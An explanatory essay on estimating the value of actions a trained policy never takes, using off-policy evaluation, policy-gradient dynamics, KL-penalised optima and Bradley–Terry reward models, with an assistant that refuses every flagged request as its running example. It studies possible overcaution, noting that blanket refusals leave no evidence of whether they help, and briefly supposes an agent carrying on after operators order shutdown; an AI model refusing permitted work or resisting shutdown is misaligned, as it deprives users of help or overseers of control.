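# Learning the value of untaken actions when a trained policy never explores them

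## The missing evidence: actions a policy never takes

An untaken action is one that was available in some situation but that the decision-maker never chose there. Doctors, advertisers and economists have long had to ask what such actions would have led to. The same question now arises for AI systems, because developers often train them to respond to a certain kind of situation in the same way every time. A model that refuses every request of some type produces many records of refusals and none of answers, so anyone who wants to know whether refusing was better than answering has no answers to compare with the refusals.

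Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical feedback. A *context* is the information the system has when it chooses, such as the conversation so far for a chatbot. An *action* is one of the options available to it. A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each context. A random policy gives each action a probability. The *reward* is a numerical score for the result of the action, and the *value* of a policy is its average reward. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) writes this as V(π) = E[R], where the average is over contexts, the actions drawn by the policy π, and any randomness in the reward.

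*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating the value of one policy, the *target policy*, from data recorded under another, the *logging policy*. Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, describe it as the counterfactual question of what would have happened if the target policy had been running at the time. The answer can serve as a forecast only if the mix of contexts and rewards stays the same afterwards.

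### Refusal, defection and shutdown

Some refusals are absolute by design. Anthropic's published guidance for its Claude models lists hard constraints that Claude should never cross, whatever the instructions or arguments, such as giving serious help to people trying to build weapons capable of mass casualties. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes similar hard rules, mostly prohibitions, that neither users nor developers can override. Anthropic concedes that treating a line as uncrossable may be a mistake in a small number of cases, and it warns that unhelpful answers have their own drawbacks. But if a model never crosses these lines, it leaves no record that anyone could use to identify the mistaken cases. That lack of evidence is surely acceptable for weapons, but less obviously so for the much larger class of requests that merely look suspicious.

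An agent that never cooperates has a similar gap in its history. Suppose two agents meet repeatedly, and each time both choose whether to cooperate or to defect, which means taking an advantage at the other's expense. An agent that has defected in every round has often seen how others treat a defector, but never how they would treat a cooperator or whether cooperation would have lasted beyond the first round.

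If an agent always shuts down when its operators tell it to, there is no evidence of what happens when it carries on, or, if it never shuts down, of what shutting down leads to. Operators will mostly be glad to lack evidence about disobedience (the hard constraints forbid undermining Anthropic's ability to oversee and correct its models), though they may still want to know how much damage a single lapse would do.

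### Likelihood, consequences and worth

Discussions of these cases tend to conflate how likely the policy is to take the action, what would happen if it did, and how good or bad the outcome would be.

A tester who sends a thousand suspicious requests and gets a thousand refusals has learnt how likely the model is to refuse such requests. The refusals contain no information about what a compliant answer would have included, or what the user would have done with it. The log has no cases of harm from compliance because it has no cases of compliance, so it supports neither the view that the refusals prevented harm nor the view that they were pointless.

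The value of an untaken action can remain unknown even when its consequences are known. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) study how to compare language models using usage records. They distinguish the output a model would have produced from the score that output deserves. Developers can often find the output by rerunning the model on a stored conversation. The score is harder to determine because users choose their own models. A reader who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and then rate it generously, so a model's ratings partly reflect which users chose it.

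Jin and Syrgkanis prove that replayed outputs and a small experiment that assigns models at random are enough to recover each model's value, under assumptions that include single-round use. The ordinary usage log, however large, only reduces the estimation error. The proof also requires the replayed outputs to be of a kind that appeared in the experiment. A developer may therefore be able to generate the missing answer to a refused request but have no basis for scoring it, if no user in the experiment received such an answer.

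### What it takes to learn an effect from records

Epidemiologists have studied this problem closely because they often cannot run the experiments they want. Hernán and Robins (2024) give three conditions in *Causal Inference* under which records can replace an experiment.

*Consistency* requires the action being evaluated to be the same as the action in the records. This is often not trivial, because one label can cover different actions. For example, "complying" with a request can mean giving full instructions or giving a general explanation with a warning. If the compliant answers in a log are mostly general explanations with warnings, their average score may be a poor guide to the value of giving full instructions.

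The condition of *no hidden common causes*, which Hernán and Robins call exchangeability, requires the record to include everything that influences both the choice of action and the outcome. In their heart transplant example, suppose that doctors prefer to give hearts to non-smokers and the investigators don't know this. Patients with new hearts will then do better partly because fewer of them smoke, but the investigators will attribute the whole difference to the transplant.

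*Positivity* requires every action being compared to have a probability above zero in every kind of case that occurs. If doctors always transplant when a patient is in critical condition, no critical patients go without a transplant, so the data can't show what would have happened without one. The condition is also called overlap or full support. For policies, Agarwal and Kakade need only a one-sided version, in which the logging policy must give non-zero probability to every action that the target policy might take in the same context.

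Statisticians call a quantity *identified* when unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, fix it uniquely. If several values fit the same data, the quantity is not identified, and a larger sample won't help. Hernán and Robins call their own conditions "often heroic". Investigators can never verify from the data that there are no hidden common causes, because they would need to know how patients would have fared under the treatment they did not get. But they can sometimes check positivity by looking for empty cells in a table.

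AI systems tend to have a different problem from the hidden common causes that worry epidemiologists most. Randomising the actions, as *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* assumes the designer does, rules out hidden common causes. So does logging everything the policy's choice depended on, even if the policy is deterministic. (A filter that used a user's account history would reintroduce them if the log omitted that history.) A model that always refuses a certain type of request may therefore have no hidden common causes but still fail positivity, which experimenters usually take for granted, because it never answers those requests.

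### Zero and nearly zero

Positivity can fail in two ways. In a *structural violation*, the probability of the action is exactly zero for some group of cases. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025) point out in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* that the average effect is then not identified, so more records of the same kind would not help. In a *practical violation*, the probability is above zero but so small that the action is absent or nearly absent from the sample. The effect is still identified, but estimates vary widely from sample to sample. The *no-overlap region* is the set of situations in which the logging policy never takes the action.

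An empty cell in a table can mean that a choice was impossible for that group, or that it was possible but the sample happened to miss it. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, call the first a deterministic violation and the second a stochastic one. In their made-up sample of 246 people, sorted into four groups by two background variables, all fifteen people in one group took the action. Perhaps people in that group cannot do otherwise. Or perhaps each of them had a 1 percent chance of not taking it, in which case a group of fifteen would contain no exceptions 86 percent of the time. Only background knowledge can decide between the two explanations.

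Zivich and colleagues also discuss an intermediate case. Doctors avoid giving penicillin to patients with a known allergy to it, but mistakes happen, so the probability of treatment is not strictly zero. They are still willing to call this a structural violation.

Models that refuse requests raise the same difficulty. A written rule describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match its specification, partly because no training process can cover every situation. Language models also sample their words from probabilities that are seldom exactly zero. Suppose a model has refused all 2,000 suspicious requests in a log. If a separate filter is blocking every such request, more logging will never show the model complying. If the model complies with about one request in a thousand, a log of 2,000 would still show no compliance about 14 percent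 of the time, and more logging would eventually record some, though slowly.

Policies that give some actions exactly zero probability are common outside AI safety too. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) calls full support an unreasonable assumption for many real systems, especially those with many possible actions, many of them bad. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in software that orders videos, products or job listings. Large companies often run such software without any randomness, because trying out unusual orderings is inefficient and risky. In the paper's toy example, three items can be ordered six ways. The logging policy always shows the same ordering, which the new policy would show a tenth of the time. The other nine-tenths of the time, the new policy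 would show orderings that were never logged. Inverse propensity scoring weights each logged reward by the new policy's probability divided by the logging policy's, so for those orderings it would have to divide by zero.

### Two worlds with the same log

A short proof in *Exploration Scavenging* (Langford, Strehl and Wortman, 2008) is an obstacle to any attempt to get round these zeros by analysis. The paper concerns internet advertising, where a company would like to know how a new way of choosing ads would have done without running it. The setting is the *contextual bandit*. In each round, the world produces a context and a reward for every possible action. The system sees the context, picks an action, and then sees only that action's reward.

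They begin with a case where the logging policy always takes action 1 and the target policy always takes action 2, which makes evaluation, in their word, "hopeless". Their first theorem shows that having plenty of both actions in the log is not enough to fix this. Their example has two contexts, 0 and 1, each occurring half the time. The logging policy takes action 0 in context 0 and action 1 in context 1, so each action makes up half the log. The target policy does the reverse. The rewards differ between two possible worlds, D and D′. Bold marks the rewards that appear in the log.

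| Context | D: reward of action 0 | D: reward of action 1 | D′: reward of action 0 | D′: reward of action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | **1** |

In both worlds, D and D′, the logging policy takes action 0 in context 0 and earns 0, and takes action 1 in context 1 and earns 1. Both contexts are equally common in D and in D′, so the two worlds generate logs with the same statistics, however long they run. The worlds differ only in the cells that are not bold, and the target policy takes only the actions in those cells. It always earns 0 in D and 1 in D′. This is the largest possible difference on a scale from 0 to 1, and no method can determine from the logs which value is correct, because it would receive the same input in both worlds.

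The problem is that an action's overall frequency hides its frequency within each context. In context 0, action 1 has probability zero. Similarly, if a model answers every cooking question and refuses every chemistry question, its behavior might look varied, with a 50 percent refusal rate, but it provides no evidence of what happens when the model answers a chemistry question.

Langford and colleagues also show that a simple count-based average can estimate the value of any target policy if the logging policy chooses actions without regard to the current context and takes each action often enough. The logging policy can even be deterministic, such as one that strictly alternates between two actions. For 10,000 rounds split evenly between two actions, they give a loose guarantee that the error is below about 0.15 with 95 percent confidence. Commercial ad systems typically don't meet the first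 condition, as they acknowledge, because those systems use the context to choose ads. A useful safety-trained model wouldn't meet it either, since it has to consider the request when deciding whether to refuse.

*Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) also compares two matched worlds, but for decisions that unfold over many steps. In one variant, each logged episode has probability p of revealing which world is real, and otherwise looks the same in both. If the two worlds are equally likely, the best possible guess after n episodes is wrong with probability ½(1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a thousand, the error probability is about 18 percent after a thousand episodes and keeps shrinking with more. When p is zero, it stays at one half, the same as random guessing, however many episodes are logged.

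### An assistant that refuses flagged requests

In an invented example, an assistant logs 10,000 requests. A filter flags 2,000 as suspicious, and the assistant refuses all of these. On each of the 8,000 ordinary requests, it complies or refuses at random, each with probability ½. Reviewers score every outcome from 0 to 1, based on both its use to the person asking and any harm to others. We assume that "comply" means the same thing throughout and that the log stores everything the choice depended on, so positivity is the only condition in doubt.

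| Requests | Number | Chance of complying | Average score if it complies | Average score if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8,000 | ½ | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Flagged | 2,000 | 0 | no record | 0.5 |

The current assistant averages 0.6 on ordinary requests and 0.5 on flagged ones, or 0.58 overall. A policy of always refusing would score 0.5, but it is not immediately clear what a policy of always complying would score.

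The flagged requests are the no-overlap region, where the setup makes the overlap violation structural. They make up a fifth of all requests. This share matters because, according to Agarwal and Kakade, a bias of the order of the fraction of contexts on which the target and logging policies systematically disagree is in general unavoidable.

The 0.7 from ordinary requests may not apply to flagged ones. The filter presumably flags requests for a reason, and if the reason is good, complying with them would go worse than usual. If the filter is oversensitive and mostly catches nurses asking about overdoses and novelists asking about poisons, complying might go better than usual, since these people badly need an answer. An average of 0.1 or 0.9 for complying with flagged requests would fit the log equally well.

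## What training teaches an agent about actions it does not sample

Besides the refusing assistant's log, we can look to its training for evidence of the value of complying with flagged requests. Training shaped the assistant by rewarding some responses more than others. We can infer from its refusals that complying scored worse only if it complied often enough during training for those scores to affect its policy. If it rarely or never complied, its estimate of the value of complying, if it has one, depends on the learning method.

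### The signal for a rare action

A language model usually chooses actions using a *softmax*. The network assigns a number z_a, called a *logit*, to each action a, and the probability of that action is exp(z_a) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all actions. *Policy-gradient* methods sample an action, score it, and shift the logits so that better-than-average actions become more likely. The *advantage* A of an action is its expected reward minus the policy's average reward in that situation.

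Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, works out what a single sample does. Suppose the policy samples action c, which has probability P_c, and the learning rate is η. The logit of c changes by η(1 − P_c)A_c. The logit of every other action o changes by −ηP_oA_c. Averaging over all the actions the policy might have sampled gives the expected change in the logit of any action j:

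η(P_jA_j − P_j Σ_c P_cA_c) = ηP_jA_j

A policy's advantages average to zero under that policy, so the expected gradient on an action's logit, leaving out the learning rate, is the action's probability times its advantage. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives the same product for multi-step decisions, multiplied by a factor for how often the policy reaches the situation.

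An action with probability one in a million and an advantage of 1 has an expected gradient of one millionth. If its probability were ½, the expected gradient would be half a million times larger.

Even one millionth is an average, and the policy almost never samples the action. When it does, the push on the action's logit is nearly as large as it can be, because 1 − P_c is close to 1. But at a probability of one in a million, only about one in 125,000 groups of eight samples contains the action. A training run that draws 512 responses per step, all in situations where the action has this probability, would sample it about once every 1,950 steps.

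The logit of an unsampled action still changes slightly, by −ηP_oA_c, but this change depends on the advantage of the sampled action, not on the unsampled action's own reward. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) traces this effect in language models that learn from automatically checked answers. If rewards outweigh penalties in a batch, the update slightly lowers the logits of all unsampled tokens (words or pieces of words), including correct ones, so a falling probability is not in itself evidence that an action is bad. If penalties outweigh rewards, the update slightly raises them all.

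*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves a related result for softmax policies. If two reward functions differ only on outputs that are improbable at the start of training, training on either one produces nearly the same policy. The paper presents this as a benefit, because mistakes in the reward for those outputs do little harm. But it also makes it hard to infer the reward from the policy. Complying could be worth much more or much less than refusing, and the trained model would look almost the same, as the logs did in the two advertising worlds.

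Whether a model's refusals reflect evidence about complying can depend on its training history. Suppose one model complied with 30 percent of flagged requests early in training, scored badly and stopped. Its refusals reflect such evidence, at least by the standard of the training reward. Another model started with a one-in-a-million chance of complying and never did, so complying was never scored. Both now refuse every flagged request, and only the training records (the sampled responses and their scores) would show which history a given model had.

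### Groups with equal rewards

Many current systems train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and compares them. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model, defines a response's advantage as its reward minus the group's average reward. If the assistant refuses a flagged request eight times and every refusal scores 0.5, all eight advantages are zero, so the rewards have no effect on the policy.

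In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) calculate how often all the answers in a group get the same grade when each is marked either right or wrong. If each answer is right with probability p, all G answers in a group get the same grade with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that is 17 percent when p is 0.2 and 92 percent when p is 0.01.

When one study trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, only 45.8 percent of groups contained both right and wrong answers, so the rest gave no reward signal. Discarding unanimous groups and drawing again raised the share to just 47.1 percent. The study's own method, which uses a short trial run to predict which prompts will start producing mixed groups, reached 60.7 percent. But it deliberately gives little weight to prompts that the model keeps failing, because the model can't yet learn from them.

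Differences in reward within a group don't always teach the model about actions it didn't sample. Suppose all eight sampled answers are refusals, and the polite ones score 0.55 and the curt ones 0.45. The model will learn to refuse politely, but it will learn nothing about whether to refuse, because no group contains a compliant answer.

A model's behaviour can still change when a group is unanimous. The GRPO objective usually includes a penalty for drifting away from an earlier model, and that penalty has its own gradient. The network also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on cooking questions can alter its answers to chemistry questions, though this would be generalisation from cooking rather than learning from chemistry rewards.

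### How value-based methods fill the gap

Some methods, of which *Q-learning* is the best known, explicitly estimate the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s. After each recorded step, Q-learning moves the estimate towards a target, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes as y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The maximum is over every action a′ available in s′, including those nobody has tried there.

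If the estimates are in a table, an untried action's entry keeps the initial value the programmer chose. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) prove that a table learned from a fixed dataset converges to the correct values for an imaginary world in which every unrecorded action ends the episode at once and gives a reward equal to its initial value. For example, if refusing flagged requests has earned 0.5 and complying is untried, the table ranks complying below refusing if the entry for complying starts at 0, and above it if the entry starts at 1.

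A neural network estimates the value of every action by generalising from the actions in its data, rather than storing a separate entry for each. Fujimoto and colleagues call the resulting mistakes *extrapolation error*. If a familiar action in s′ is worth 0.5 but the network wrongly values an untried one at 0.9, the maximum is therefore 0.9. With no immediate reward and a discount of 0.9, the target for the previous step becomes 0.81 when it should be 0.45, and this inflated value then enters the target for the step before that. Learning estimates from other estimates is called *bootstrapping*, and it lets an error about one untried action spread to actions that the data cover well.

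Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on a simulated hopping robot. In one set-up, two agents with the same algorithm learned from an identical stream of data, but only one of them was choosing the actions. The other did much worse in every trial. In another, an agent learned from a million steps of expert behaviour and soon abandoned the expert's actions for others that it overrated. An agent that acts in the world will try an overrated action and find out. An agent with a fixed dataset never does. (An underrated action can escape correction even in the world, because an agent that always picks its top estimate won't try it. Deliberate exploration exists partly for this reason.)

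To fix this, they restricted the agent to actions resembling those in the data. They also proved that, in an environment without randomness, a fixed dataset allows error-free evaluation of a policy for arbitrary rewards only if the policy keeps to recorded situation–action pairs, which is the positivity condition again. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), a follow-up on Atari games, existing algorithms did worse than the policy that had generated their data, and a version of the restricted method did better than those algorithms.

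Later work mostly took two routes, which *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes as keeping the policy close to well-supported actions and making the value estimates pessimistic about unsupported ones. The underlying problem remains. In robot-control data that *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) examined, recorded actions averaged about 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum size, but the actions with the highest estimated value were nearly always at the edge of the permitted range, where there were no data.

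Methods can also be too cautious. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) points out that methods which learn only from recorded actions miss any gains they might have made by generalising a little. In *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood*, Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025) instead smooth the estimate for an unrecorded action towards the estimates for nearby recorded actions, and report near-accurate values close to the data.

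That may work for a robot arm, where a slightly larger push usually has a slightly larger effect. What counts as nearby is less clear for a flagged request, and a network might carry over the 0.7 from ordinary requests. If a pessimistic method instead gives complying a low value, that isn't evidence that complying is harmful, because the algorithm's designer built in the pessimism.

### The optimum under a penalty for leaving the reference policy

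Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning often penalize the model for moving away from the *reference policy* π_ref, the model from which training starts. The usual penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses from the new policy π. A larger β keeps the new policy closer to the reference.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a short derivation of the best policy under this penalty. For a fixed prompt, the aim is to maximise

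Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

with the probabilities adding up to one. Setting the derivative for each response y to zero makes log π(y) equal to log π_ref(y) + R(y)/β plus a constant. The optimum is therefore

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula is older than language models: *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory and earlier reinforcement learning.

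Suppose there are two actions, and the reference policy takes the rare one with probability one in a million. The rare action's reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.1. The exponential factor is exp(10), about 22,000, which raises the odds from one in a million to 0.022. The optimal probability is about 2.2 percent. It is very sensitive to β:

| β | Factor exp(1/β) | Optimal probability of the rare action |
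|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

All of these figures assume that the rare action's reward is known, but in training by sampling it is unknown until the action is sampled. At the start the policy equals the reference, so the penalty has no gradient, and the only expected push on the rare action's logit is the one millionth given earlier. To reach the optimum, that logit has to rise by 10 relative to the other action's. If the first sample of the rare action raises it by 1, the action's probability goes from 1 in a million to 2.7 in a million, and the wait for the next sample is still long.

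The developers also wouldn't notice that anything was missing. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) states the standard result that a policy falls short of the optimum by β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. Here, a policy that never leaves the reference would fall short by about 0.002 on a scale where the two actions differ by 1, which is too little to see in most training curves.

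Lowering β makes the optimum favour the rare action more, but it doesn't make sampling more likely to find that action. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small β can even do harm if the network cannot represent the exact optimum, because training then tends to drift towards a few correct outputs that are easy to learn and lose the variety that the optimum would have kept.

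If the reference policy gives an action zero probability, the optimal policy does too, whatever the reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy gives every action some probability, so does the optimal policy. The paper treats this as a guarantee against collapse onto a few actions. That seems too strong, because a probability can be positive but too small to matter.

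*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) bounds the total probability that a trained policy gives to strategies other than the best one, when the penalty averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the new policy's. That probability is at most β times the reference policy's probability of those strategies, divided by the gap in reward. For example, let β be 0.1, the gap in reward be 1, and the reference probability of the rare action be one in a million. If the common action is better, the trained policy takes the rare action at most one time in ten million. If the rare action is better, the trained policy takes it at least 90 percent of the time, compared with 2.2 percent under the usual penalty.

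### When a probability ratio reveals a value

The formula for the optimum can also run backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

R(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

for response y to prompt x. *Reward Auditor* (2025) uses this expression to get an implicit reward from models that developers trained directly on people's preferences between answers. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. In the two-action case, β times the difference in log-ratios at the optimum comes to exactly 1, the true gap in reward.

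This reading requires the policy to be at or close to the optimum, and there is no reason to expect that for an action that training never sampled. If the rare action's probability stayed at one in a million, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm 0, so the implied gap is roughly zero whether the action is excellent or terrible. If training on other prompts happened to lower the probability tenfold, the implied gap would be about −0.23, even though no reward for the action contributed to the change. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) similarly notes that the learned reward is more reliable where it matters when the comparison data consists of responses close to what the policy will produce.

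The reference model also has to be available. *Reward Auditor* describes a fallback that sets the reference probability to 1 when it isn't. This treats an action that was always improbable as if it were bad. In the two-action case, it gives the rare action an implied disadvantage of 0.38, although that action is actually better by 1.

The comparison fails across prompts, even at the optimum, because the constant no longer cancels. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* shows that, for single tokens, the optimal policy's log-ratio reflects the value of every possible continuation, weighted by how likely the reference model is to write it. A high ratio for "Sure" at the start of an answer therefore depends on what the reference model tends to write after "Sure". Even when every condition holds, the result measures value under the training reward, which may itself come from a model fitted to human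 judgments.

### Small probabilities that become exact zeros

A softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, but the software that samples from it often does. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both set the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescale those of the tokens they keep.

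Suppose the first token decides whether the model refuses or complies, and the model has reached the optimum, where it complies with a probability of 2.2 percent. The refusal token then has a probability of 97.8 percent. Sampling with top-p at 0.95 keeps only that token, so the model never complies. This is an ordinary setting, which NVIDIA recommends for running a model of the DeepSeek-V3.2 type locally.

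The DeepSeek-V3.2 team also uses truncation during training, to avoid sampling and training on extremely improbable tokens. Their method reuses responses from a slightly older version of the policy and reweights them by the ratio of new to old probabilities. If only the old policy discarded some tokens, the ratio would compare probabilities over different sets of actions. Their "Keep Sampling Mask" prevents this by recording which tokens the sampler discarded and removing the same ones from the new policy when computing the update. The team reports that this keeps the model from drifting between languages.

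A discarded token then has zero probability in both policies, so it gets no gradient at that position. The practical violation of positivity becomes a structural one for as long as the token stays below the cut-off. But the underlying network still gives the token some probability. Training elsewhere could raise it back above the cut-off, and a tester who can turn truncation off can sample it.

### Questions gained and lost in reasoning training

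In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested how reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers changes which questions a language model can answer. For each question, they sampled many responses from the model before and after training, under the same settings, and recorded whether at least one response from each version was correct. Models with 1.5 billion parameters got up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics question and up to 2,048 per question on most other benchmarks.

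They mainly examined ProRL, a project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for unusually long. Of 3,404 questions, the original model and the project's second version, ProRL-1.5B-v2, both solved 2,388, and neither solved 793. The trained model solved 48 questions that the original did not, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed 175 that the original had solved. All the other models also lost more questions than they gained overall, though the margin was small for the larger ones. For example, one with 14 billion parameters gained 8 and lost 23.

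These losses occurred while the models were getting better by the usual measure. ProRL's average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks rose from 54.5 to 65.4 percent. On individual puzzle tasks, the comparison could depend heavily on the number of attempts:

| Task | Original, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Most attempts shown | Original, most attempts | ProRL, most attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
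| leg_counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| family_relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |
| graph_color_vertex20 | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| arc_1d | 1% | 4% | 2,048 | 57% | 68% |
| boxnet | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |

The last three rows are the study's counterexamples, where ProRL kept its lead at the largest number of attempts. Graph colouring is the most striking, but the original model eventually solved 90 percent of those puzzles, so training mostly made rare successes common. On boxnet, the gap was still wide after 16,384 attempts. Wu and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the model to combine skills it already partly had, or to format its answers in a way the checker accepts, though they had already adjusted the prompts and marking to allow for the original model's formatting.

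The losses are harder to reconcile with theory. Wu and colleagues prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the ideal penalised optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which is at least 1, so no question should become harder to solve under that policy. Some losses could be bad luck in sampling, since a question counted as lost may still have a small chance of success, but luck probably doesn't explain all of them. On lost questions from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, ProRL assigned a lower probability than the original model did to reasoning written by another model, Claude Sonnet 4. The tests also used top-p sampling at 0.95, so a solution that needed a discarded token would have counted as unreachable.

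Another comparison used one model trained in two ways on the same problems. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, maintained or increased the number of questions solved within 256 attempts on all six benchmarks. Reinforcement learning reduced that number on four. One plausible reason is that the worked solutions include steps the model would rarely have sampled itself. However, the study compares whole training recipes, so it cannot isolate the cause. It also measures correct answers, and the ratio of gains to losses may differ for refusals.

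### Keeping rare candidates in play

BroRL, which shares several authors with *The Invisible Leash?*, argues that some of these limits come from drawing too few samples. A ProRL model had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. Its mathematics scores started rising again when the number of responses per prompt was raised from 16 to 512, while continued training with 16 lowered them.

Drawing more samples helps most with actions that are uncommon but not extremely rare. If a token has a 1 percent chance, the probability of missing it falls from 85 percent with 16 draws to 0.6 percent with 512. For a one-in-a-million token, the probability of missing it is above 99.9 percent even with 512 draws.

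*Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) shows that rewards and penalties can both concentrate probability on the model's most probable token. The model samples this token most often, so rewards reinforce it most. When a penalty lowers the probability of another token, most of the freed probability also goes to the top token. The paper's method changes the update to share part of each reward among the few most probable tokens, and to penalise the top token more heavily when it leads to a wrong answer.

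In a toy problem with six correct sequences, standard GRPO settled on one of them. Adding a bonus for randomness recovered all six but cut accuracy to 48 percent, because the bonus also favoured dead ends. The proposed method kept all six with 100 percent accuracy. On real mathematics benchmarks, it improved a 7-billion-parameter model's results with both one attempt and 256 attempts per problem.

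*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the objective of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty can only counteract. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that the policy settles on outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In expectation, this removes the disadvantage of rare outcomes, but in practice an outcome with a probability of one in a million would still contribute nothing in almost every batch, and an enormous amount in a batch where it appeared.

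Peng and colleagues' method has a different limit. It protects only tokens that are already among the model's top few candidates, and if the model almost always refuses, those may all be ways of beginning a refusal.

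## What reward learning can infer from comparisons and choices

The reward used to train a language model often comes from a *reward model*, a second network that developers fit to people's choices between pairs of answers. People can judge answers that the assistant would never give, so their choices might supply the value of complying with a flagged request, which is missing from the assistant's log. This depends on which pairs of answers people compared.

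### Fitting rewards to choices

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer i a utility u_i, and the probability that a person prefers answer i to answer j is

P(i beats j) = exp(u_i) / [exp(u_i) + exp(u_j)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(u_i − u_j))]

Developers fit the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable. If people prefer a polite refusal to a curt one 75 percent of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the fitted difference in utility is ln 3, about 1.10.

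Comparisons can reveal only the gaps between utilities, because adding the same constant to every utility leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes. The unit is also arbitrary. Li and Xu (2026) point out in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* that multiplying the utilities and the noise in people's choices by the same number changes nothing. A gap of 1.10 therefore means only that people pick one answer three times out of four, which might reflect a strong preference expressed carelessly or a mild one expressed carefully. The gap also does not translate directly into a difference on the reviewers' scale from 0 to 1.

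Utility gaps add up along chains of comparisons, so if A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 2, then A beats C by 3, even if nobody compared A with C. This relies on the formula, which rules out circular preferences, though real people sometimes have them. Statisticians draw a *comparison graph*, with a point for each answer and a line between any two that someone compared. *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021) cites a classical result that the data identify the utilities, up to the shared constant, if and only if this graph is connected. If the graph falls into separate pieces, each piece has its own free constant, so *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) requires one extra condition per piece.

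### Two refusals and two compliant answers

Suppose people judge four answers to the same flagged request. They prefer a polite refusal to a curt one 75 percent of the time, and a general explanation with a warning to full instructions 90 percent of the time. Nobody compares a refusal with a compliant answer. The gap between the refusals is 1.10 and the gap between the compliant answers is ln 9, about 2.20. Infinitely many sets of utilities fit these choices perfectly, including these three:

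| | Fit 1 | Fit 2 | Fit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Curt refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation with warning | 2.20 | −2.80 | 7.20 |
| Full instructions | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Chance that the explanation beats the polite refusal | 75% | 2% | 99.8% |

Both refusals are better than both compliant answers in fit 2 and worse in fit 3. A million more comparisons of the same two kinds would make the estimates of the 1.10 and 2.20 gaps more precise, but would not help choose between the three fits.

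Comparing one answer from each pair would be enough to infer how strongly any answer in one pair is preferred to any answer in the other. Suppose full instructions beat the polite refusal 20 percent of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4. The explanation beats full instructions at 9 to 1, so its odds of beating the polite refusal are 9 × ¼, or 2.25 to 1. That is a 69 percent chance, although nobody compared those two answers.

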